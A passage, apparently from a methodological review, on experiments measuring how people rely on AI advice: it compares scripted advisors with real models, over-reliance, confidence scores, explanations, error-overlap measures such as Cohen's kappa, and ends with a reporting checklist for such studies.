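Without a matched experiment, the best alternative is to compare studies with similar tasks. The formula above gives a common scale, which is the share of the gap between their own accuracy and the advisor's that people close. For example, a person who goes from 60% to 70% with an 80% accurate advisor has closed half the gap. When people can't tell good advice from bad, this share equals their switch rate.

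Bansal and colleagues collected such figures from earlier studies, and the table adds three more.

| Task | Advisor | Person alone | Advisor alone | Person with advisor | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat content of meals | Script | 46% | 75% | 74% | 97% |
| Income of a person | Trained model | 65% | 75% | 73% | 80% |
| Fake hotel reviews | Accuracy apparently set by the researchers | 55% | 73% | 69% | 78% |
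| Fake hotel reviews | Trained model | 51% | 87% | 75% | 65% |
| Fake hotel reviews | Trained model | 55% | 86% | 74% | 61% |
| Coffee machines, X-ray view | Script | 66% | 75% | 70% | 44% |
| Written medical cases | GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% | 11% |

(The figures for coffee machines and medical cases are medians.)

The figures for the scripted studies are 97% and 44%, and those for trained models on classification tasks fall between them. Whether the advisor is scripted or a trained model evidently doesn't by itself determine how far people follow it. The figure for GPT-4 is much lower, but the physicians in that trial chose when to consult a chatbot instead of seeing a recommendation on every case, so some may never have received its answer.

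The three rows on hotel reviews are the closest match. The one with a 73% accurate advisor comes from a 2023 experiment by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe. The AI had the same accuracy on three very different tasks, which suggests that the researchers set it in advance, by scripting its answers or choosing the cases. Participants started from about the same level as those with the trained models and closed more of the gap, although their advisor was less accurate. But some of them saw descriptions of how well the AI did on each type of case, which may have made them more willing to follow it.

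In another task in the same experiment, participants classified pictures of birds. They were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the advisor, which was only 73% accurate, so they must have rejected most of its mistakes. Whether there was synergy depended on the task, since the interface and the kind of participants were the same.

### Confidence scores

Bansal and colleagues used a genuine model on two review tasks and split its 50 predictions on each task at the median confidence. On both tasks, the model was right on 24 of the 25 predictions above the median and 18 of the 25 below it. Treated as two levels, high and low, the model's confidence scores have a discrimination of 0.72, much lower than the 0.99 of some scripted confidence scores.

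People used a genuine model's confidence scores about as well as scripted scores of similar quality. When shown only the model's prediction and confidence score, participants judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the model alone and 82% for people alone. In Li and Steyvers's coloured-dots experiment, people who saw scripted confidence scores with a discrimination of 0.76 also beat the advisor by a few points.

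The genuine scores in the study by Marusich and colleagues helped very few people beat the model. This is probably because participants who predicted credit risk had little to add to the model's predictions, whereas anyone can read a beer review about as well as a trained classifier.

### Explanations and over-reliance

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether explanations improve decisions, both on the reviews and on a third task, which used 20 questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The model answered 65% of these questions correctly, and people alone answered 67% correctly. On all three tasks, people working with the model were more accurate than either the model or people alone, but explanations didn't improve accuracy significantly more than a confidence score did.

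The average combined two opposite effects. Explaining the predicted answer helped people when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong, at least for beer reviews and the LSAT. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy by one point when the prediction is correct and lowers it by five when the prediction is wrong. With a model that is 84% accurate, the net gain is 0.84 − 0.80 = 0.04 points. The same explanation would lower accuracy by 1.4 points with a 60% accurate model and raise it by 0.7 with a 95% accurate one.

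On book reviews, explaining the prediction instead raised accuracy by five points when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model made most of its mistakes there on reviews that people found easy, so participants noticed them and became cautious. About 30% of participants on book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. But the researchers also write that the model's errors matched human errors more closely on book reviews than on the other tasks, which is hard to reconcile with this account.

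Studies with scripted advice also have mixed results. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. On hard mazes, people who also saw an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. The researchers argue that people check advice when an explanation makes checking easy. The fat-content study fits this argument, since people noticed more of the scripted errors when they could compare the meal with similar plates.

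The results may differ because some explanations were easier to check than others, even if people treat scripts and models alike. A route drawn through a maze can be checked at a glance. The LSAT explanations were short arguments for the model's answer, and judging them takes nearly as much work as answering the question. The researchers also wrote these arguments themselves, including a plausible one for each wrong option, because they found no automatic method that could. But explanations also did harm on beer reviews, where they were the model's own highlights, so who wrote the explanation can't be the whole reason for the harm.

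In both kinds of study, the effect of explanations also changed with task difficulty. Highlights seemed to reduce agreement with a real model's errors on easy biographies but not on hard ones, while the maze explanations helped on hard mazes. This is probably because a complete route through a hard maze contains the evidence needed to check the answer, while a highlighted word in a hard biography may not.

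The pooled analyses don't resolve the question. In the 2024 analysis, augmentation was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found significantly more augmentation when the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). This could mean that generative AI gives better explanations, but the researchers treat such comparisons as exploratory because studies with explanations also differ in other ways. Augmentation can also rise along with over-reliance if the advisor is usually right.

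### Radiologists and wrong advice

The annotations in the brain-scan study came from working software, so its results provide a rough check on the scripted mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

| Readers | Mammograms with a scripted advisor: drop from right to wrong suggestions | Brain scans with working software: drop caused by false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 60 points | 40 points |
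| Moderately experienced | 57 points | 13 points |
| Very experienced | 37 points | 0 points |

The two columns measure different things, because only the brain-scan study included readings without AI. Suppose that radiologists working alone would have been right on 63% of the mammograms for which the AI gave wrong suggestions, as inexperienced readers working alone were on the brain scans. The drops would then be about 43, 38 and 18 points. The drop for inexperienced readers would be almost the same in both studies, but the drops for more experienced readers would still differ.

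Chance could explain some of the remaining difference. Each figure for the brain scans rests on 30 readings, apparently by three people looking at ten scans. Even if those readings were independent, the result of zero for the very experienced readers would be compatible with a true drop of more than 20 points. The kind of error also differed. A reader can rule out a falsely marked aneurysm by looking closely at one spot, but has no particular spot to check when a mammogram is given the wrong category.

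Readers in the British study, which used a commercial AI on mammograms, resembled the scripted study's participants more closely. Of the cancers that the AI missed, they found nearly 50% fewer when using it than when reading alone. But they did better with the AI than alone on the mammograms that it wrongly flagged. A general reluctance to recall women when working with the AI would explain both changes, and trusting the AI when it flagged nothing would then not be the only reason for the lower sensitivity. The cancers that the AI detected could help to test this, because a general reluctance to recall should lower sensitivity there too.

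The genuine AI systems in these studies were wrong more often than the scripted advisor because the researchers testing them had chosen cases to include many failures. The scripted advisor was wrong on 24% of the mammograms, the British product on 47%, and the brain-scan software apparently on about half the scans.

A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals included an unaided baseline, which the scripted mammography experiment lacked. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, that correct AI support made participants ten times as likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below the baseline. The tenfold figure almost certainly refers to odds. If so, someone who is right 60% of the time alone would be right about 94% of the time with correct advice. The effects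 are in the same direction as in the radiology studies, but the review is a second-hand source and doesn't say how much accuracy fell after wrong advice.

### Language models' own mistakes

Studies of language models seldom measure over-reliance the way scripted studies do. The experimenter often doesn't know which answers were wrong until afterwards, and many studies never measure how well the model performs alone. Only about 9% of the results in the 2026 analysis could be used to calculate synergy.

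*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Edward McFowland and colleagues, appeared in a journal in 2026 but used an early version of GPT-4. The experiment gave 758 management consultants business problems to solve and gave some of them access to the model. On a problem chosen because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants with access were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

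In the scripted meal study, wrong advice that appeared immediately lowered people's performance by 41 points. In both experiments, people did worse with wrong advice than with no advice. The consultants may have lost less because of their expertise, because they were free to question or ignore the model, or because GPT-4 didn't give everyone the same wrong answer. The participants' motivation may also matter. Scripted studies often recruit crowdworkers, and in the 2026 analysis, crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants.

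Choosing a task that the model fails is a form of curated sampling, so the consultants' result doesn't show what happens when errors occur at their natural rate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) comes closer to showing this. A default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, and reviewers check whether each case meets a list of legal requirements. An assistant, presumably built on a language model, gave recommendations on each requirement, and its errors were not preset. It was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every requirement. Reviewers who worked with it generally did better than either the assistant alone or unassisted reviewers, a synergy that is missing from the pooled averages.

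Over-reliance affected only a few cases per requirement in the default-judgment study, whereas people in the scripted studies often accept around half of the wrong advice. These results don't necessarily conflict. The default-judgment study counts cases in which assisted reviewers relied on a wrong recommendation and unassisted reviewers got the answer right, and that count depends heavily on how often the advisor is wrong.

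Suppose reviewers judge whether each of 300 cases meets a requirement. Without advice, they are right 80% of the time, both in cases where the advisor is right and in cases where it is wrong. With advice, they give up half of their right answers when the advisor is wrong and correct half of their mistakes when it is right.

| Advisor's accuracy | Wrong recommendations | Right answers lost | Mistakes corrected |
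|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75 | 30 | 22.5 |
| 95% | 15 | 6 | 28.5 |

The reviewers behave identically in both rows. With the 95% accurate advisor, over-reliance causes errors in only six of 300 cases, and corrections outnumber these errors by nearly five to one. With the 75% accurate advisor, the errors outnumber the corrections. Studies that find over-reliance rare with a working assistant and studies that find it common with a scripted one can therefore both be right.

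## Matching a script to a real model and reporting it

Experimenters can record a real model's answers instead of guessing how an AI would fail. They can then copy the pattern of its errors into a script and raise the number of errors to what the study needs. Afterwards, they can estimate how people would respond to a system that fails on a different mix of cases.

### Recording the model and the people

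The experimenter starts with a pool of cases that have known answers, many more than any participant will see, and records the model's answer, confidence score and explanation for each. Pilot volunteers then judge the same cases without advice. No volunteer has to judge the whole pool, as long as several people judge each case.

Researchers use the volunteers' answers to sort the cases into easy and hard and to identify which of the model's errors people would have made anyway. It is better to use different volunteers for each task. With only a few answers per case, some cases end up in the hard group by chance, so reusing the same answers would make that group look harder than it is.

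Suppose the pool contains 400 hotel reviews, half easy and half hard. As in the example on error placement, people working alone are right on 90% of the easy reviews and 50% of the hard ones. The model is right on 85% of the pool. Each count below is an average over the volunteers.

| Reviews | Both right | Only the model right | Only the person right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (200) | 171 | 17 | 9 | 3 |
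| Hard (200) | 82 | 70 | 18 | 30 |
| All (400) | 253 | 87 | 27 | 33 |

The model made 60 errors, 48 of them (80%) on hard reviews. People working alone were also wrong on 33 of the 60, so the error overlap is 55%.

### Measuring overlap with Cohen's kappa

People are wrong on 30% of all the reviews, so some of that overlap would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) applied it to errors in *Beyond accuracy* (unrelated to the two other papers with that main title), to find out whether image-recognition networks and people fail on the same pictures. The formula is

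κ = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of cases on which the person and the model are both right or both wrong. The share expected if their errors were independent is c_exp = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a), where h is the person's accuracy and a is the model's. A κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means both err on exactly the same cases.

In the pool, c_obs is (253 + 33) ÷ 400, or 0.715, and c_exp is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15, or 0.64, which gives a κ of 0.21. If the experimenter copied only how the model's errors split between easy and hard reviews and chose the errors at random within each group, κ would be about 0.10 and the error overlap 42%. About half of the similarity therefore comes from which reviews the errors fall on within each group.

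According to *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), κ is twice the covariance between the model's correctness and the share of people who are right on each case, divided by 1 − c_exp. Calculating it therefore doesn't require any one person to judge all 400 reviews.

A low κ is easy to misread, because a gap in accuracy limits how high κ can go. If people are right 70% of the time and a model 97%, κ can't exceed 0.13, even if people also fail on every case the model gets wrong. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that κ must approach 0 as a model's accuracy approaches 100%. An experimenter who compares a script with a model should therefore report the error overlap and both accuracies along with κ.

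The measure is also noisy. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials, so the true value behind the 0.21 could be anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.3. They recommend using at least 1,000 trials and accuracies around 75%, and calculating the interval by bootstrapping, which means recalculating κ many times on cases drawn at random, with repeats, from the original set.

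Geirhos and colleagues found a κ close to 0 between networks and people in two of their experiments. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low values at least partly to differences in accuracy. Later models have come closer to people. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 on distorted images. On one vision task in *More Accurate, Less Human*, the strongest models reached 0.54 to 0.59, while pairs of people averaged 0.49.

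A script that scatters its errors at random, giving a κ near 0, would therefore imitate those recent models poorly. But all these figures come from vision tasks, so they are weak evidence about hotel reviews or loan applications. κ also varies widely between people, from 0.15 to 0.81 among the 45 pairs in the 2026 study, so a script can match only the average participant.

### Choosing the trials

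Each participant judges 20 reviews. At the model's accuracy of 85%, only three recommendations would be wrong, so the experimenter raises the number to five. One of the five errors should be on an easy review and four on hard ones, to match the model's pattern. The 15 correct recommendations should cover eight easy reviews and seven hard ones, close to the model's ratio of 188 to 152.

The experimenter draws these trials at random from the recorded answers, with a new draw for each participant. Every error then comes with the model's own wrong answer and explanation, and only the share of errors is artificial. The expected error overlap stays at 55%, but κ rises from 0.21 to 0.26 because the script is less accurate than the model. Adjusting the cases to keep κ constant would distort the overlap.

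Confidence needs the same treatment. If the model was highly confident on 272 of its 340 right answers (80%) and on 24 of its 60 errors (40%), the script should show high confidence on 12 of its 15 right recommendations and on two of its five wrong ones. This keeps discrimination at the model's 0.70, because discrimination depends only on how confidence scores are distributed within right advice and within wrong advice.

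Any curated sample with extra errors is less well calibrated than the pool it came from. For example, low-confidence advice was right 65% of the time in the pool but is right only 50% of the time in the script. Showing "high" and "low" instead of percentages avoids displaying a false number, and the experimenter can truthfully tell participants how often advice with each label is right in the set they will see.

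If nobody has a model for the task, the experimenter can still script a chosen degree of overlap. Klein and colleagues built a simple simulation for planning experiments that would also work for generating a script. On a certain share of cases, the advisor is right or wrong as a volunteer was, and on the rest its errors are independent of the volunteer's. For volunteers who are right 70% of the time, an advisor with 75% accuracy and a κ of 0.2 would copy the volunteer on 19% of cases and be right on 76% of the others.

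That κ is between the advisor and the volunteer it copied, and new participants agree with that volunteer only partly. If two people typically have a κ of 0.5 with each other, the advisor's κ with a new participant will be about 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. To reach 0.2 with new participants, the experimenter should aim for 0.4 with the volunteer.

### Carrying a result over to another system

A finished study can be informative about systems that fail on a different mix of cases, as long as its advisor made some errors at every level of difficulty. The estimate is a weighted average:

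over-reliance on the new system = Σ (share of its errors at each level × over-reliance measured at that level)

In the example on error placement, over-reliance was 28% on easy cases and 80% on hard ones, so a script that splits its errors evenly between the two gives an average of 54%. The hotel-review model makes 80% of its errors on hard cases, so the estimated over-reliance for that model is about 70% (0.2 × 28% + 0.8 × 80%).

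Even so, people would end up with the advisor's wrong answer less often with the model (in about 104 of 1,000 cases) than with the script (135), because the model gives wrong advice less often.

The weighted average assumes that people behave the same way at each difficulty level whatever the advisor's overall accuracy. This may well be false, since people respond to stated and observed accuracy, and the new system might be much better than the script. If a better reputation raised people's switch rate by ten percentage points on easy and hard cases alike, the estimate would go from 70% to about 75%. With feedback, participants also keep revising their opinion of the advisor, so the rates measured in a short session may differ from those they would settle on.

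It also matters whether, within a difficulty level, the model tends to make errors on the same cases as people. The 80% figure assumes that half of the participants would have been wrong without advice on the hard cases where the advice was wrong. But people working alone were wrong 62.5% of the time on the hard reviews that the model got wrong, and 25% of the time, rather than the assumed 10%, on the easy reviews that it got wrong.

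A better estimate keeps the participants' switch rates but uses the new system's overlap with human errors. If e is the share of people who, without advice, are wrong on the cases the system gets wrong, and s is the share of the others who switch to the wrong advice, over-reliance at each difficulty level is e + (1 − e)s. With the example's switch rates of 20% on easy cases and 60% on hard ones, over-reliance is 40% and 85% respectively, and the overall estimate is 76%.

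An experimenter can test the assumption about accuracy by running two groups on the same 20 cases. One group gets five wrong recommendations and the other gets two, both of which also appear in the first group's script. If the groups accept those two equally often, the acceptance rates probably carry over within that range of accuracy, but they may not hold for a system that is wrong once in 200 cases.

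### A benchmark for the best possible use of advice

An over-reliance rate, reweighted or not, doesn't measure how well people could have done with the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares participants with a rational decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses between the person's first answer and the advisor's. Unlike an ordinary reliance measure, this comparison distinguishes following the advice too often or too rarely from following it on the wrong occasions.

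The calibrated 20-trial script has ten trials at 90% confidence and ten at 60%. A participant might be right 70% of the time without advice on both kinds of trial, and switch to the advice in 60% of disagreements, ignoring the confidence score.

| Quantity | How to get it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | The better of always keeping one's own answer (70%) and always accepting the advice (75%) | 75% |
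| Rational benchmark | Accept the advice at 90% confidence, keep one's own answer at 60% | 80% |
| Best score at the participant's switch rate | Switch in 60% of disagreements, starting with those at 90% confidence | 78.5% |
| Participant | Switch in 60% of disagreements, chosen without regard to the score | 73% |

The participant falls seven points short of the benchmark. Switching too often accounts for 1.5 of those points, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. Switching on the wrong trials accounts for the other 5.5, which they call discrimination loss (a property of the person's choices, unlike the discrimination of confidence scores). They divide both by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, here five points, so the reliance loss is 0.3 and the discrimination loss is 1.1.

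The rational decision-maker switches in 42.5% of disagreements. Guo and colleagues define over-reliance as a switch rate above the rational one, so by their definition this participant over-relies. But if an interface lowered the participant's switch rate to 42.5% and the participant still didn't look at the score, accuracy would drop from 73% to 72%. An interface that helped people notice the score would be much more useful.

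Guo and colleagues found the same imbalance in real data when they re-analysed the LSAT task from an experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues. Bansal, Wu and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. In the re-analysis, people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from choosing the wrong questions on which to accept the AI's answer.

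They also looked at a 2019 study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, in which people judged hotel reviews with help from a model far more accurate than they were. Even the rational decision-maker gained almost nothing by consulting the people's answers, so the design left hardly any room for synergy.

A known script makes the benchmark much easier to calculate. With a real model and written cases, every case is unique, so nobody knows the true probability that the model is right on it. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two bounds. For the upper bound, they treat the observed data as the true distribution, which in effect lets the rational decision-maker know the answers. For the lower bound, they group similar cases and average over each group. Their main analyses use the upper bound, which makes people's losses look as large as possible, although they say the lower bound supports the same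 conclusions.

In the example, the experimenter sets advice with a 90% confidence score to be right on nine trials out of ten. The only unknown is how accurate people are alone, which the experimenter can estimate from a pilot or from the first answers in the sequential format. Together, these accuracies give a benchmark for using the confidence score well. A participant who can also tell when their own first answer was a guess could beat it.

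In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) recommend simulating an ideal participant at the design stage to check whether the study can detect the effect of interest. Here the ideal participant gets 16 of 20 answers right, and one who accepts everything gets 15. If the script showed 75% confidence on every trial, the ideal participant would also get 15, because the confidence scores would not help participants decide which answers to accept.

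The benchmark is a fair standard only if participants could have worked out the best response from what the experimenter told them. According to Hullman and colleagues, participants need to know the possible answers, how the experimenter will score them, and enough about how the advice relates to the truth. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but they had given participants enough information in at least one condition in only 10 of the 39.

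Participants in the example would need to learn, from an explanation or practice with feedback, that "90%" means right nine times in ten. In the study where researchers described an advisor as 85% accurate although it was right on 58% of the main cases, participants started with a wrong belief. Hullman and colleagues call the resulting drop in performance "prior loss" and distinguish it from errors of reasoning.

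### What a paper should report

Researchers in human-robot interaction have had reporting guidelines for simulated systems for over a decade. *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012) reviewed 54 experiments from 2001 to 2011 in which a person secretly controlled some part of a robot. In 90.7% of them, the researchers limited what this "wizard" could make the robot do, but only 5.4% reported training the wizard beforehand and 3.7% reported measuring the wizard's errors. Its guidelines include questions about who the wizard was, whether the wizard knew the hypothesis, how the researchers controlled deliberate and accidental errors, and whether participants found the simulation convincing.

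A loosely reported finding can easily change meaning as others repeat it. Jansen and Colombo cite Riek's review for the claim that only 3.7% of such studies include deliberate errors, but its abstract gives 3.7% as the share that reported measuring wizard error. A study can include planned robot mistakes without measuring the wizard's errors.

A fixed script doesn't require training a wizard, but its design raises other questions, so the checklist below adapts the guidelines to scripted advice. Authors can fill it in, and reviewers can check their answers.

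| Item | What authors should state | What reviewers should question |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the advice | Script, curated sample, flipped predictions or unaltered model, with the model's version and the date of recording | The word "AI" with no account of what produced the output |
| Accuracy | Accuracy in practice and in the main trials, for each kind of advice, beside people's accuracy alone on the same cases | One overall figure, especially if some advice was only partly wrong |
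| Error placement | The rule for choosing the wrong cases, the number at each level of difficulty, the error overlap, and κ with its interval | An over-reliance rate without people's unaided error rate on those cases |
| Order | Positions of the errors, any opening run of correct advice, and whether the order varied between participants | Errors that all fall in one part of the session |
| Confidence | How many right and wrong recommendations carried each score, with calibration and discrimination | Scores that the paper calls "calibrated" without further detail |
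| Explanations | Who or what wrote them, their full text, and any difference between those for right and wrong advice | Explanations that reveal the errors by their wording |
| Instructions | The exact words about the advisor's source and accuracy, the feedback and the rule for bonuses | A claim that people were biased when they lacked the information to do better |
| Belief checks | The questions, their timing, and the number of doubters in each condition | Exclusions that differ between conditions |
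| Data | One row for every trial, and the script itself | Averages only |

Readers can use the last item to check many of the others. Each row should contain a participant code, a case code, the trial's position, the first answer, the advice with its score and explanation, the final answer, the correct answer and the response time. A study with 200 participants and 20 trials each produces 4,000 rows, which fit in an ordinary spreadsheet.

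Readers can use that file to calculate over-reliance under any of the competing definitions, reweight the result for a system the original researchers never considered, or check whether one or two cases produced most of the effect. Authors who worry that future participants will find the script online can release it after they finish collecting data for any follow-up studies.
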